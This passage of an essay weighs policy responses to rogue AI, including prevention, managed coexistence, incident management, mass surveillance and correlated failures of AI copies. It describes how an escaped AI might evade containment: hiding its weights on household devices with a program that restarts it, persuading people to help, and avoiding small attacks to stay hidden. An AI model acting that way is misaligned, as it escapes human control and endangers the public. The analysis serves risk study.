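People who favor prevention doubt that anyone could contain a sufficiently capable rogue AI. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), Bengio argued that once the method for building a superintelligent AI is public, one person who wants to kill millions could cause a catastrophe. Companies and armies could also build a rogue AI by accident while competing to make more autonomous systems. He proposed national laws and treaties against giving autonomy to AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. He thought AI without goals of its own could still help scientists. Companies have since sold far more capable agents to the public, so his limit would now mean taking widely used products off the market.

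Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, wants a global shutdown of advanced AI development, which governments would enforce by controlling or eliminating the most advanced chips. He argues that tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe, and that more research funding won't change this soon. If he is right, nobody could confirm that containment was keeping the harm within a set limit.

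Prevention reduces the number of new rogue AIs, much as lower recruitment reduces the number of new cartel members. This makes it more promising than repeated purges, but it does little about rogue AIs that have already escaped or small models that don't need advanced chips. A complete shutdown of AI, which goes further than Krueger's proposal, would disable the lawful systems that might find and delete the rogue ones.

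Supporters of managed coexistence, such as Ball and Barnett, would let law-abiding autonomous AIs earn a living, because a total ban would push them into crime or deception. This could make the underworld smaller, but it would not restrain an AI with aims like Aum's, so coexistence also needs some protection against the worst attacks.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) concentrates on what to do after an AI has escaped. The first step is to stop it from operating freely by cutting off the data centers, networks, robots, factories or electricity it needs. Gruetzemacher accepts that the AI may survive this step, so authorities must neutralize it before they lift the restrictions, or it could resume operating freely. For example, it might have hidden its weights on many household devices, along with a program that monitors the news and restarts it when the restrictions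 end. In this framework, containment is an emergency measure, not a way to live with rogue AI for decades as states live with the Mafia.

The strongest measures could be catastrophic. Gruetzemacher's mildest response affects at most one data center, while the most severe shuts down power and production and could harm billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care. He would use each response only when the AI threatens to do about as much damage as the response would. Emergency food supplies and backup power would make a shutdown less harmful, so governments could justify acting earlier. These preparations would also weaken the premise that eliminating rogue AIs would do too much harm.

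Other safeguards would reduce the harm a surviving rogue AI could do. Robots could be built to need regular authorization from human-controlled hardware, and people could keep the ability to shut down power plants by hand. These barriers rely on physics and cryptography, so defenders wouldn't have to outthink the AI. They are the best argument for tolerating some rogue AI, because they could lower the yearly risk even if nobody finds every copy. But Gruetzemacher acknowledges that experts don't yet have a complete list of the safeguards needed, and an AI might still persuade people to help it.

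### The vulnerable world hypothesis and the cost of surveillance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are technologies with beneficial or mixed effects, but a black ball is one that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilization will at some point become extremely likely, unless states get much better at preventing crimes and cooperating with each other. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

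Bostrom observes that many states already "struggle to subdue organized crime". He adds that states might have to adopt unprecedented surveillance if an invention let criminal enterprises grow much more easily. AI systems that can copy themselves could be such an invention.

Bostrom's reasoning also shows why reducing the number of dangerous actors may help little. Suppose nobody knows whether a catastrophe would take one rogue AI or a million, and the number needed is equally likely to fall within each factor of ten in between. If there are 1,000 rogue AIs, the chance that they are enough is 50 percent. Halving their number lowers it only to 45 percent. Bostrom thinks that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilization would reduce the danger from a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, by only about 5 or 10 percent. By contrast,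 halving the number of burglars might prevent nearly half of all burglaries. Containment that only limits the number of rogue AIs is therefore weaker protection than the same policy against ordinary crime.

Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what near-perfect prevention might require. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyzes the recordings, and officers step in when someone seems to be preparing an attack. He calculates that, at $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of its economic output. Eliminating rogue AI would require watching computers, including private ones, as well as people, because a copy could be running on any computer. The same system could also read nearly everything people write.

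Bostrom accepts that such surveillance could protect dictators and make people afraid to hold unpopular views, and he doesn't say whether the benefits would outweigh these harms. Bengio rejects the idea, partly because he doubts that it would work. A government with that much power would probably put keeping it ahead of both protecting human rights and preventing an AI catastrophe. El Salvador, where the courts can no longer restrain the president, shows the danger of concentrated power on a smaller scale.

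Ćirković adds in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule may create more people who want to destroy civilization. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence, but the PCC's formation after the Carandiru killings suggests that state brutality can help create criminal groups, though not necessarily apocalyptic ones. Ćirković would instead map possible technologies in advance and steer research away from the most dangerous ones. This would threaten liberty less if it worked, but it requires predicting future inventions.

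### Whether rogue AIs would lag behind lawful ones

Containment is more plausible if the strongest AI systems stay on the side of the law. AI companies have far more computing power than an AI hiding on household devices, so rogue systems would probably be weaker at first. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has examined the related "strategy-stealing assumption", that people whose AI systems share their goals could copy any strategy a hostile AI uses to gain power. If so, the outcome would depend mostly on which side started with more resources. But some strategies are useless to people. For example, a rogue AI could release a deadly virus, but people could not retaliate with one because it would not harm the AI.

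A lag also only delays the danger. Suppose rogue AIs stay two years behind the best lawful ones. Once a lawful AI can design a virus capable of causing a pandemic, society has two years to prepare before rogue AIs can do the same. That may be enough time to improve vaccines and screen DNA orders, but only if governments use it. And there is no lag if one of the strongest systems goes rogue. The attack on Hugging Face came from agents at a leading AI company.

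### Whether copies would fail or attack together

Suppose there are 1,000 rogue AIs, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of attempting a catastrophic attack in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one tries is about 1 percent. If they are copies that always make the same decision, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that all of them try.

Copies that all make the same decision are therefore much safer than independent AIs if a single attacker can cause the catastrophe, but more dangerous if success takes hundreds of attackers at once, because independent AIs would almost never manage that. Real copies would probably fall somewhere in between, since they have different tasks and memories but can also persuade each other, as the agents on OpenAI's message board did.

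Lawful AIs that guard against rogue ones could also go rogue, for the same reason, if they were built from the same model. Society would then lose its guards just when it needed them. Using several independently developed models as guards would reduce this risk.

### Whether small incidents would give enough warning

Even a dangerous underworld might be tolerable for a time if smaller incidents reliably preceded larger ones and governments acted on them. Bostrom thinks people would support drastic measures after a few spectacular attacks. But he points out that the superpowers lived with an obvious danger of nuclear war for decades and achieved only limited disarmament.

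Aum gave plenty of warning before its subway attack. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* reports that residents near the cult's Tokyo headquarters complained of foul smells in June 1993. On July 1 they saw mist coming from the roof and made 118 complaints. The cult had refused to let officials inspect the building, and the authorities had not restricted its activities because they lacked strong evidence of a crime. Police took samples of the substance, but according to Bleek, nobody tested them until after the subway attack almost two years later. Bleek also notes that the cult grew bolder as its earlier crimes went unpunished.

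The AI incidents of 2026 have made rogue AI easier to take seriously, but they may be a poor guide to the most dangerous systems. An AI that understood how people would react to a small attack would have a reason to avoid one, just as Provenzano had a reason to end the Mafia's bombings. Incidents would then come mostly from careless AIs, and a year with few incidents could mean either that few rogue AIs remained or that those that remained were good at hiding.

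A clear warning could also come too late. Bostrom estimates that a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, while the time between discovering a danger and needing protection from it could be hours or days. He suggests governments could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, but a future government could then use it against its own citizens. Gruetzemacher's barriers also take time to build, but they are much less useful to a dictator, so governments have less reason to wait for a warning before building them.
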